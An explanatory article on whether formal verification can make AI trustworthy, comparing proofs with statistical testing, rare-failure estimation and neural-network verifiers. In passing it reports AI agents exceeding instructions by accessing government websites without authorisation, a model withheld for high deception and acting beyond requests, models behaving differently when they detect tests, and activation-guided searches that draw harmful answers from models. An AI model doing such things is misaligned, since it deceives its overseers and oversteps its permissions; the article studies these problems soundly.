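# Can formal verification make AI systems trustworthy where end-to-end training cannot?

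## What is the argument that only verifiable AI can be trusted?

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets a written requirement in every situation the proof covers. It became its own field in the 1980s, and by 2000 engineers routinely used automatic provers to check chip designs and critical software. Researchers have also built a compiler (CompCert) and the core of an operating system (seL4) with machine-checked proofs.

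Developers build most of today's capable AI systems differently. They fit a large neural network to data and then test the result, without writing down how the system should reach its answers. One school of thought holds that such a system can never be trustworthy where lives depend on it, and that only a system with a proof can be. A system is trustworthy if people would be right to rely on it for a stated task at a stated level of risk, whether or not anyone does.

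### A network that steers from pixels

The older way to build a self-driving car splits the job into stages. One module finds the lanes and other vehicles, another tracks where the vehicles are going, and a third plans a path. End-to-end training instead fits one network to map raw inputs to final outputs. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) describes the underlying principle as keeping every part of the system adjustable by the same procedure and training all the parts together.

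Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, built a small example. Their smallest network takes in a colour image 84 pixels wide and 28 high, which is 7,056 numbers, and outputs one number, the steering command. It steers a simulated Tesla along a highway at a constant 20 miles an hour. Between the image and the command sit 5,152 artificial neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x by weights w, adds up the results, subtracts a constant b, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero if it is not:

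f(x₁, …, xₙ) = max(0, w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ − b)

Training sets the weights and the constants using examples, each of which pairs an image xᵢ with the steering command yᵢ that a competent driver would give. A loss function L measures how far the network's output Φ(xᵢ) is from yᵢ. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, then repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the sum of L(Φ(xᵢ), yᵢ) over the examples. Ghalan and her co-authors first trained a larger network on examples from a conventional steering algorithm. Whenever that network drifted out of its lane, they added the correct recovery to the examples and trained it again. They then trained the small network to copy the larger one, and nobody wrote a rule about lane markings at any stage.

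Every weight in this network is in a file, and a patient person could recompute its steering commands on paper. A neural network is, as Kutyniok writes in *How Can Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Be Ensured?*, "a purely mathematical object". But nobody can explain how those numbers relate to the road, so nobody can say why the network turns left at a certain bend. In a hand-written program, a line such as "if the car is half a metre left of centre, steer right" has a purpose that an engineer can state and check separately. The weights of a trained network mostly have no such purpose, because the effect of each depends on thousands of others and on the current image. *Does current AI represent a dead end?*, an article from BCS, the British professional body for computing, argues that current AI systems have no internal structure that relates meaningfully to what they do, so engineers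 cannot build or verify the parts one by one.

A network is a black box in the sense that people can observe its behaviour and see every number inside it, yet still be unable to say why it does what it does.

### What goes into a verifier and what comes out

A verification problem consists of a description of the system (S), a description of its environment (E), and a property to establish (P). E covers all the inputs and situations the system may meet. The question is whether S satisfies P in every situation that E allows. The specification is P stated precisely enough for a formal proof.

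In the steering example S is the set of trained weights. For E, Ghalan and colleagues rendered two views from the same camera position, one in clear weather and one in fog, and took every blend of the two:

x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_fog − x_clear), for every s from 0 to 1

The number s sets the strength of the fog, and P limits how far the steering may drift as s changes. The car has 0.668 metres to spare on either side of its lane, so the researchers calculated that it can tolerate a sustained steering error of about 0.84 degrees.

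A verifier can return "yes", sometimes with the proof, or "no", usually with a counterexample, which is a specific situation within E where S breaks P. In practice, it often returns no verdict because the method runs out of time or is too coarse to settle the matter. The lack of a verdict does not mean the system has a fault.

A "yes" applies only to the S, E and P that were checked. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that engineers should name the properties they have verified instead of calling software "formally verified". For example, a proof about fog does not establish anything about rain. Ghalan's team left rain out because the simulator draws it with a random element that a blend of two images cannot represent.

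### One proof and ten tests

Here is a program of five lines. Someone supplies a number n, and the program computes a total.

```
total = 0
i = 0
while i < n:
    total = total + 2*i + 1
    i = i + 1
```

S is these five lines, running on whole numbers of any size. E allows n to be any whole number from 0 upward. P is that the program stops with total equal to n².

Running it for n = 0 to 9 gives 0, 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, 36, 49, 64 and 81, so it passes all ten tests.

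The proof runs nothing. It rests on one fact, which holds every time the computer arrives at the "while" line: total equals i².

- At the start total and i are both 0, and 0 = 0².
- Suppose total equals i² at the beginning of a pass through the loop. The pass adds 2i + 1, and i² + 2i + 1 = (i + 1)². Then i goes up by one. So total is again the square of i.
- Since i starts at 0 and goes up by one each time, it must reach n, and there the loop stops. At that moment total equals i² and i equals n, so total equals n².

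If the fourth line is changed to also add the whole part of i/10, the program gives the same output for n = 0 to 9 and still passes the ten tests. It first fails at n = 11, where it gives 122 instead of 121. Someone attempting the proof would get stuck at the second step, because the sum no longer equals (i + 1)² once i reaches 10, and that value of i leads to the counterexample n = 11. Keles describes proofs as claims about all cases and tests as claims that some case exists.

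The proof depends on S and E as much as on the algebra. If E allowed negative numbers, n = −3 would give 0 rather than 9, because the loop would never start. On a machine that keeps only the last 32 binary digits of each number, n = 65,536 would also give 0. The proof has no mistake in either case, but it is about a different environment in the first and a different machine in the second.

A verification method is *sound* if everything it reports as proved is true of the system as described. Running ten inputs and reporting the property as proved if all ten pass is unsound, because this method would accept the altered program. A method is *complete* if it can prove everything that is true of the described system, given enough time. Many useful methods are sound but not complete. A tool that tracked only the smallest and largest value of each variable could prove that the little program's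 total never drops below zero, but it could never prove that the total equals n², so it would return no verdict on that property.

A *certificate* is a proof, or some other mathematical object, that a simple program can check, so nobody has to trust whoever produced it. The three steps above would be a certificate if somebody wrote them in a formal language. Finding a proof can take a very long search, but checking one is quick. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of a 300-line Python checker for MetaMath, a language that can express all of mainstream mathematics.

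### The argument in five premises

1. Trust in high-stakes use needs assurance about situations that nobody has tested.
2. End-to-end training followed by testing cannot give that assurance.
3. Formal proof can give it.
4. Today's theory is too weak to prove what matters about trained systems.
5. So AI that people can trust in such uses needs breakthroughs in foundational theory.

The fifth is really the conclusion. The reasons for the others come from several places.

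Arguments for premise 1 usually compare AI with older dangerous machinery. In the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and fifteen colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, observe that aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass exceptionally strict certification. They argue that AI systems in equally dangerous roles should meet standards at least as strict, and that above some level of risk the developer should have to supply the evidence. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026), Sifakis writes that critical systems must fail no more than about once in a hundred million hours of operation (10⁻⁸ failures per hour). Over that much use, a system will meet situations that no test covered. It may also change its surroundings. Human drivers, for instance, may become more aggressive around automated cars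 once they are used to them.

Premise 2 starts from Sifakis's point that a failed test refutes a property, but no finite number of passes establishes it for every situation. The same is true of ordinary software, as the altered program illustrates, but there engineers can at least measure which statements and branches their tests have exercised. Sifakis sees no meaningful equivalent for neural networks, even when their internals are fully visible, because tests that activate every neuron can still miss dangerous situations on a road. On one of the two routes in the steering study, testing every combination of ten fog strengths across 133 camera positions would take 10¹³³ tests, and would still leave out the strengths between those ten.

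Dalrymple and colleagues add that testing assumes the test inputs resemble those the system will receive in use. A system that could detect when it was being tested might behave well only then. They also note that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI regulation, holds that good test results cannot show that a system lacks a hidden property, and reports that lawmakers have begun to ask for more than tests provide.

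Tegmark and Omohundro make the boldest case for premise 3. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They also cite Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement that is true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof from those axioms. A computer has only finitely many states, so they reason that if a safety property of a computer system has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and will use it if it is malicious or controlled by someone malicious. This is why their paper is subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Dalrymple and colleagues require somewhat less. Their "guaranteed safe" framework accepts either a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm, both relative to a mathematical model of the world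 in which the system acts.

On premise 4, Sifakis grants that researchers have proved restricted properties of networks, such as local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input do not change the network's answer. He denies that such results provide a basis for verifying the safety of a whole system. Tegmark and Omohundro call the inner workings of language models "far too messy" for easy verification.

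Kutyniok, a mathematician in Munich, is the clearest supporter of premise 5, holding that only a deep mathematical understanding of how networks train and decide can make AI reliable. The Fields medallist Tsimerman (2026), in *We Don’t Know How AI Systems Work. Mathematics Can Help*, likewise calls mathematics critical to understanding the foundations of a technology. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a precedent from civil engineering. They report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

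The step from the first four premises to the fifth also assumes that only testing or proof could supply the assurance, and that the proof has to be about the trained network itself. Some people who accept premises 1 to 3 reject the second assumption. Tegmark and Omohundro want to use networks to discover algorithms, have AI rewrite those algorithms as ordinary code with a proof attached, and deploy only the code. Tegmark (2025) still recommended this two years later in *Provably Safe AI*, with a human writing the specification and a small checker examining the proof. The guaranteed-safe framework lets the network stay a black box if a verifier can establish that the system, or each of its outputs, meets the specification. Both approaches need breakthroughs in automatic proof-finding, models of the world and specifications more than they need a theory of how networks learn.

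People who reject this conclusion offer three alternatives. Supporters of testing hold that statistics on a system's observed behaviour can show that its failure rate is low enough for a given use, even if the system is a black box. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme for regulators based on this idea. Supporters of monitoring rely on a runtime monitor, a component that watches the system in use and intervenes when something departs from what is allowed or expected, so nobody has to foresee every situation. Others would settle for proofs of limited properties. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, recommends proving specific security properties of AI systems and the infrastructure around them, while accepting that this cannot eliminate all risks.

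## How much safety can testing establish?

Testing can give some assurance about situations nobody has tested, so Premise 2 is too strong if it is read literally as saying that end-to-end training followed by testing can give none. A tester who draws cases at random from the conditions of use learns something about the cases left out, just as a pollster learns about millions of voters by asking a thousand of them. The dispute is about how much assurance testing can give, which can be calculated exactly in the simplest case.

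### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of the situations it meets, and nobody knows p. A tester draws n situations at random, each independently of the others, and the system handles every one correctly. The chance of such a clean run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

because the system has to succeed n times in a row, each time with probability 1 − p. If p is large, a clean run takes remarkable luck. Statisticians usually rule out any value of p that would make the chance of a clean run smaller than 5%. The largest value they cannot rule out solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

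n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n tests with no failures, is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

The 95% describes the test procedure. If the true failure rate is above 3/n, n tests will produce at least one failure about 95% of the time or more. This does not mean that a particular system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 3/n, because that chance also depends on what there was reason to believe about the system before testing. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n instead of 3/n. A single failure among the n tests raises the 95% bound to about 4.7/n.

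For small n, the exact equation gives a slightly lower figure than the rule. Ten tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of 26%, so the altered squaring program's ten passes would have been weak evidence even if the inputs had been random.

After a million tests without a failure, the bound on the failure rate is 3 in a million, which allows about 3,000 failures over a billion uses. That number would be acceptable if the failures were bad film recommendations, but not if they were wrong drug doses.

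When a machine runs continuously, testers count hours of operation instead of separate tests. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a billion hours, they have to run it for about 3 billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure. With a thousand copies running at once, this would take about 342 years. Estimates of how many miles a self-driving car must drive to demonstrate its safety use the same arithmetic.

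### Two papers from 1993

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite the billion-hour target as the requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners. They point out that it is less extreme than it looks, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a one-in-ten chance of one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The official figure left out software faults because, according to the certification guidance, no available method could estimate their probability with enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini's interpretation is that regulators wanted a very low failure rate but settled for good development practice and documentation because nobody could demonstrate that rate.

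In the same year Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did the sums at NASA's Langley Research Center. Their model gives a program a fixed probability p of failing on each input. If it receives K inputs an hour for t hours, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Ktp)

If a flight controller reads its inputs ten times a second and may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, its probability of failure per reading, p, must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, one copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years on average to produce one failure, which is far too few for a reliable estimate of p.

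Much of the paper is about ways to shorten testing. One is to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one program, the rate fell from 98% to under 0.1% per input over the first six bugs. The trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program. Another way is to speed up the tests, but this helps only where inputs are rare. If a system received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough, but a flight controller receives inputs too often for this to work.

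Redundancy is a shortcut to showing that a system is very safe, but it works only if the redundant versions fail independently. Three teams might write the program separately, with the system using the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two of them fail together about 3 times in 10¹² runs. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are hard, so when one version fails the others are more likely to fail too. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, a system that seemed to have a failure chance of about 10⁻⁸ an hour could have one as high as about 10⁻².

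Littlewood and Strigini frame the problem in terms of belief. An observer starts with no idea of the failure rate and watches a program run for t₀ hours without failing. The chance that it survives another t hours is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, a program has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of running another million. Prior knowledge helps only if it is already very strong. To expect a million failure-free hours after 1,000 hours of testing, an observer must have more or less expected them before testing began.

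Neither paper concludes that engineers should prove their programs correct instead. Butler and Finelli call for a major change in design and verification methods, but they add that no experiment could show whether formal verification or redundant versions work better at such extreme rates. Littlewood and Strigini thought that proofs might one day give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, and that in 1993 there were no such problems. (CompCert and seL4 are arguably counterexamples now.)

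Their main advice was to design systems that don't need ultra-reliable software. They recommended putting safety functions in small, separate subsystems, changing trusted designs in small steps, and keeping safety monitors as independent as possible of the main controls. British nuclear guidance of the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the rule of three, 30,000 failure-free demands would support that figure. Testing is adequate for this target, provided that something else in the plant catches the remaining failures.

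Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in a newsletter article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They found their basic message still valid, but said readers had turned it into a fixed numerical limit they never intended. Cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests possible, so the doubt had moved to whether the simulation was faithful and whether the program that marked each result right or wrong could itself be wrong. They also complained that nobody was collecting figures on how often "proved" properties turned out to be false, a gap that weakens any argument from the weakness of testing to the strength of proof.

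### What the bound takes for granted

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent and reflect the conditions of use, that nobody is deliberately trying to make the system fail, and that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Engineers can roughly meet these assumptions for a reactor's emergency shutdown system, but they can't count on any of them for language models.

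Test questions come in families. A developer who writes 1,000 question templates and fills in each one 1,000 ways has a million tests. But if the variants of a template nearly always pass or fail together, the million tests provide about as much evidence as 1,000, and the bound on the failure rate is 3 in 1,000.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* by asking only how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. A language model chooses each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, so repeated answers to the same prompt are independent. But a thousand harmless answers to one prompt give a tester almost no information about the next prompt. Testing agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools, is difficult for a related reason. Each step depends on the ones before,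 so a task of a thousand steps is closer to one test than to a thousand.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which people test a system and those in which they use it. Even a small shift can invalidate the bound. Suppose a model always fails on a certain kind of request, which makes up one in ten million of the test cases. A million tests will miss it about 90% of the time, and the tester will then report a failure rate below 3 in a million. If the same kind of request makes up one in a thousand of the real cases, the true rate is more than 300 times the reported limit. Ordinary software has the same problem. Littlewood and Strigini noted that an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use a reliability figure from one environment to predict reliability in another. Learning theory's generalisation bounds,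 which use performance on training data to limit the error on new data, also usually assume that both kinds of data come from the same distribution.

For language models, the shift can be as small as a change in one setting, such as temperature, which controls how often the model picks unlikely tokens. Nazeri and colleagues sampled answers from one model to one prompt and found none that were harmful at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. A tester who used only the lower setting would have missed the harmful answers.

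Larger shifts come when people give models new powers. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). A test set of questions and answers cannot capture a failure like that. Testers can add such cases once they know about them, but the bound was supposed to cover the cases they did not think of.

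A low failure rate offers little protection against an adversary. If one prompt in a trillion gets dangerous instructions out of a model, random testing will almost certainly miss it and ordinary users will hardly ever type it. An attacker needs to find it only once and can then publish it. Directed search is also much more efficient than random sampling. Nazeri and colleagues compared the two with a limit of 1,000 generated tokens per run. Random sampling produced no harmful answers in the runs they tabulated, while a search that used the model's internal activity produced them in nearly every run. Their search requires access to the model's weights, which anyone can get if the developer has published them for download.

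Safety testing relies on the assumption that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. This used to be too obvious to mention, because devices such as thermostats can't tell when they are being tested. But AI models increasingly can, and a malicious developer could plant some faults in a model that are provably undetectable by testing. In either case, good test results are evidence of how the model behaves in tests, and concluding that it will behave the same way in use requires some other support.

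The bound also applies only to the exact system that was tested, which matters each time somebody repairs a fault. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a bad fix can make a program worse by any amount, so failure-free hours before the fix count for little until the new version has itself run for a long time. In a conventional program, an engineer can at least see which lines changed, but retraining a network may change every weight a little, and no one can tell from the new weights which old test results still hold.

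### Reaching rarer failures

Sampling is inefficient when almost every sample is fine, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods on small models and eight kinds of text. One family of methods, importance sampling, seeks out inputs that lead to the rare output and then corrects for making them more common. If the search makes an input a million times more common than in normal use, each failure on that input counts as a millionth of a failure. On one of their models, the best importance sampling method had an average error score of 2.2, compared with 6.5 for a baseline that gave the same guess every time.

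*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. The method works in stages and needs a score for how close the model has come to the unwanted output. Each stage sets a threshold score and measures the share of inputs that reach it, and the next stage continues from those inputs. The probability of the rare event is the product of the shares. With nine stages, each passed by a tenth of the inputs, the estimate is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion. At 1,000 inputs per stage, this would take about 9,000 inputs, whereas plain sampling would need about a billion to see the event once.

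The same paper criticizes an older approach that extrapolates from a model's internal activity. That approach treats parts of the activity as independent when they are merely uncorrelated, so it usually errs on the cautious side by overestimating the probability of rare events. Butler and Finelli warned about the same mistake in redundant software, where multiplying small probabilities is valid only if the events are independent.

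None of these figures is a guarantee. If a model has a second way of failing, far from the inputs the search explored, the estimate will be too low and the calculation will not reveal the error. Nazeri and colleagues criticize earlier work for this limitation and aim to provide a bound with a proof.

The classical method is to calculate a Clopper–Pearson interval from a sample of answers. This range contains the true probability of harm with a chosen confidence. At 95% confidence, the interval splits the permitted 5% error between its lower and upper ends, so after n harmless answers the upper end is about 3.7/n, instead of the 3/n given by an upper bound alone. The lower end is zero because a model that is never harmful would produce the same record.

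Their new contribution raises the lower bound on the probability of harm. All the possible answers to a prompt form a tree in which each branch is a choice of the next token, and the model assigns a probability to each choice. Suppose the model starts its answer with a certain token with probability 0.001, then follows it with a harmful one with probability 0.01. That path contributes 0.00001 to the total probability of harm. The total is the sum over all harmful paths, and the tree is far too big to explore completely. But the sum over the harmful paths found so far can never exceed the total, so it is a lower bound that holds with certainty rather than with 95% confidence.

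To find harmful paths quickly, the researchers recorded the model's internal activity on 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers and used the difference between the two averages as a "harmful direction". The search favours probable branches whose internal activity points in that direction. If this guide is poor, the search finds less and the bound is weaker, but the bound remains correct because its proof relies on simple addition rather than on the guide.

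In one experiment they asked Llama 3.2, a small open model, for the ingredients of an explosive. They counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. These are typical results from their experiments, each with a budget of 1,000 tokens:

| Model and request | Temperature | Harmful answers in plain sampling | 95% upper limit from sampling | Proven lower limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
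| Llama 3.2, explosive | 0.2 | 0 | 3.8% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| Llama 3.2, explosive | 0.8 | 0 | 4.9% | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama 3.2, breaking into Wi-Fi | 1.0 | 0 | 9.2% | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Phi-4, explosive | 1.0 | 0 | 26.4% | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

In the second row, the true probability of harm lies between 6 in ten million and 4.9%, so the upper limit is about 80,000 times the lower one. The upper limits are so high because 1,000 tokens make very few complete answers. By the researchers' formula, an upper limit of 26.4% corresponds to about a dozen answers.

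The paper offers its framework as a route to safety certification, but its proven lower limit can only show that a model is unsafe. A limit above zero means the model will sometimes give a harmful answer, but even a very small limit doesn't show that the model is safe. Certifying safety requires the upper limit, which still comes from ordinary sampling and shrinks only in proportion to the number of tests. The method also covers only one prompt at a time, though the researchers plan to extend it to whole distributions of prompts. It also has the problem with marking programs that worried Littlewood and Strigini in 2011. A program that checks for three terms will flag a refusal that mentions one of them and pass a dangerous answer that uses other names.

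Better statistics cannot lower the upper limit on the failure rate if the tester only samples. A system with a failure rate of 3/n passes n independent tests about 5% of the time, and when it does, no formula applied to the results can distinguish it from a perfect system. Lowering the limit requires knowledge from outside the test record, such as an assumption about how failures are spread or a proof about the network itself. Premise 2 is right to this extent. If the tolerable failure rate is one in a billion, testing alone will not establish that a system meets it, but testing can establish a rate of one in ten thousand if the test conditions resemble the conditions of use.

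### What a failed test is worth

Testing takes little effort when the goal is to find faults rather than certify their absence. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in a hundred has a 95% chance of appearing within 300 tests, and testers can find it without knowing why the model does it.

OpenAI, for example, had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release on 28 September. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and would go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it had scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and was more prone to deception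 than its predecessors. OpenAI had advertised Astra as state of the art in software engineering, cybersecurity and science, so holding it back presumably had a commercial cost.

Testing worked here as its supporters say it does, because the tests kept the model from the public even though it was a black box and no one had proved anything about it. The case is weaker evidence that a pass would have meant the model was safe. OpenAI chose both the tests and the passing standard, and Jackson's main objection is that a private company should not make such a decision by itself. A model with the same faults at a hundredth of the frequency might well have passed.

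Developers usually respond to a failed test with more training, which makes later test scores hard to interpret. Even without further training, choosing among versions can make a model look safer than it is. If a developer tries 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 3/n, then on average one of them will pass n tests by luck, and the developer will sell that one.

Training aimed at a test can raise a model's score without improving its behavior more generally. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) tested older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, on fictional ethical dilemmas. Training a model directly on similar dilemmas improved its test score but not its results in separate audits, which suggests that it had improved only on that kind of case.

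Other training in the same study carried over to very different situations. Teaching a model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas cut the model's own misbehaviour in the fictional dilemmas to about zero, although the advice cases looked little like the test. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well. Anyone who had seen only the scores on the fictional dilemmas would have counted both kinds of training as progress. It took a second set of tests to expose the problem with the first set, so testing is still useful, but a developer has to keep some tests out of the training process, and an outsider needs to know which ones.

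## Can a trained neural network be proved safe?

Besides the test record, a developer has the network's weights. A trained network is a fixed formula, so a verifier can try to work out what the formula does across a whole set of inputs without running it on each one. If f is the network, X the set of inputs and P the required property, the verifier has to establish that

for all x in X, P(f(x)) holds.

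Verifiers usually search for a counterexample, and showing that none exists proves the property (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026, *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*).

Most research concerns local robustness, where X contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in any colour value, and P is that the network still gives the right label. If ε is 8/255, each colour value can change by up to 8 of its 255 steps, which people barely notice. Even a 32-by-32-pixel image has 3,072 colour values, so X contains up to 17³⁰⁷² images, too many to test individually.

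### How hard the problem is

Engineers call the max(0, …) function in the steering network's neurons ReLU, for rectified linear unit. Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution to an NP-complete problem is quick to check, but no known method finds solutions quickly in every case.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Take three switches a, b and c, each either 0 or 1, and the condition "a is on, or b is on, or c is off". The expression

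1 − max(0, c − a − b)

equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not, and it needs only one ReLU neuron. A network can compute a thousand such conditions and add up the results. Asking whether the total can reach 1,000 is then the same as asking whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. (A few extra neurons rule out settings between 0 and 1.) This puzzle, called 3-SAT, is a standard NP-complete problem, so a method that verified every ReLU network quickly would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

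The difficulty of verification also has a limit. Each ReLU neuron is either on, passing its total along, or off. Fixing every neuron's state makes the network a linear formula, and linear programming, a fast, standard technique, then settles the question. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) uses this fact to repair a gap in the original argument, which relied on guessing the input itself without showing that the input could be written in a reasonable number of digits. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, so a useful verifier must rule out nearly all of them without checking each one.

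NP-completeness describes the worst case, so little follows from it about the networks people want to verify. It is also no reason to think that safe networks in particular are hard to verify.

Rice's theorem of 1953, a stronger result that sceptics sometimes cite, does not apply to a fixed, finite ReLU network. The theorem states that no algorithm can always decide whether what an arbitrary program computes has a given property, unless the property is true of all programs or of none. The difficulty comes from programs that may run forever, whereas a fixed network performs the same finite list of operations on every input. Its neurons divide the inputs into finitely many regions, with a linear formula in each, so an algorithm that checks every region will always reach the right answer eventually.

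The theorem would apply to a language model with unlimited running time and memory, since such a system could simulate any program. Even then, it would rule out only a method that works for all such systems, not proofs about particular programs such as the five-line squaring program.

### Bounds that cover every input

The cheapest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose the inputs x₁ and x₂ can each be anything from −1 to 1, and the network computes

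y₁ = x₁ + x₂
y₂ = x₁ − x₂
z = y₁ + y₂

Both y₁ and y₂ have the range [−2, 2], so adding the ranges puts z in [−4, 4]. This bound is correct but too wide, because z could equal 4 only if y₁ and y₂ were both 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at once. Interval addition includes this impossible case because it treats y₁ and y₂ as independent.

Linear bounds instead keep the formulas for y₁ and y₂. Substituting them gives z = 2x₁, so z lies in [−2, 2]. This proves the property "z is at most 3", which interval bounds leave undecided.

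Vorobyov and Ilyushin, who use this example, also measured how much the difference matters in a real network, a handwritten-digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons. When they replaced some of the linear bounds with intervals, the final bounds moved by as much as 792, which made them useless.

ReLU neurons complicate the substitution because their output isn't a linear formula. A method called CROWN encloses each one between two straight lines. If a neuron's total y lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, then

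λy ≤ max(0, y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

for any slope λ from 0 to 1. CROWN works backwards through the layers, replacing neurons with these lines, until it has a linear formula in the original inputs. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts the slopes to make the final bound as tight as it can.

The lines allow everything the neuron can really do, and some things it can't, so they are a *sound overapproximation*. A proof of safety for the looser model carries over to the network, but a failed proof may only mean that the lines were too loose. Suppose the example passes y₁ and y₂ through ReLU neurons before adding them:

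w = max(0, y₁) + max(0, y₂)

The true maximum of w is 2, but the interval method gives an upper limit of 4. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line for each neuron is (y + 2)/2, so w is at most (y₁ + y₂)/2 + 2. This equals x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. Neither method can prove that w is at most 2.5, although this is true.

Branch and bound splits the problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off, then calculates new bounds for each case:

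- If y₁ is negative, its neuron outputs 0, and w = max(0, y₂), which is at most 2.
- If y₁ is zero or more and y₂ is negative, w = y₁, which is at most 2.
- If neither is negative, w = y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

The cases cover every input and each satisfies the property, so the verifier has a proof. If it keeps splitting as long as necessary, the method is complete as well as sound, but the number of cases can double with each neuron. Good tools split only where the bounds are too loose. The Reluplex algorithm already postponed splitting this way, and *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) treats Reluplex as one version of the general method. Current tools compute bounds for thousands of cases at once on a graphics processor (GPU). For large networks, they usually give up completeness to save time, as *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*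 (2026) notes.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 13 tools that ran on cloud machines of equal cost. Each problem consisted of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earned none if it reached no verdict, and lost 150 for a wrong answer. Guessing would therefore raise a tool's score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses were right. The organisers then rescaled the points so that every set of problems counted equally.

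The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track (94%), 1,982 with proofs and 1,182 with counterexamples. A deliberately simple entry, which looked for a counterexample and then tried linear bounds without splitting, solved 46%. The field is also growing. Eight teams entered the previous year's competition and one withdrew, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

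The 94% depends heavily on the choice of problems. Almost a third came from a single set of sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (weights and constants), and without that set the winner's share is 91%. Its results on individual sets varied much more:

| Problem set | Parameters per network | Proofs | Counterexamples | No accepted verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone controller, stability | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
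| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
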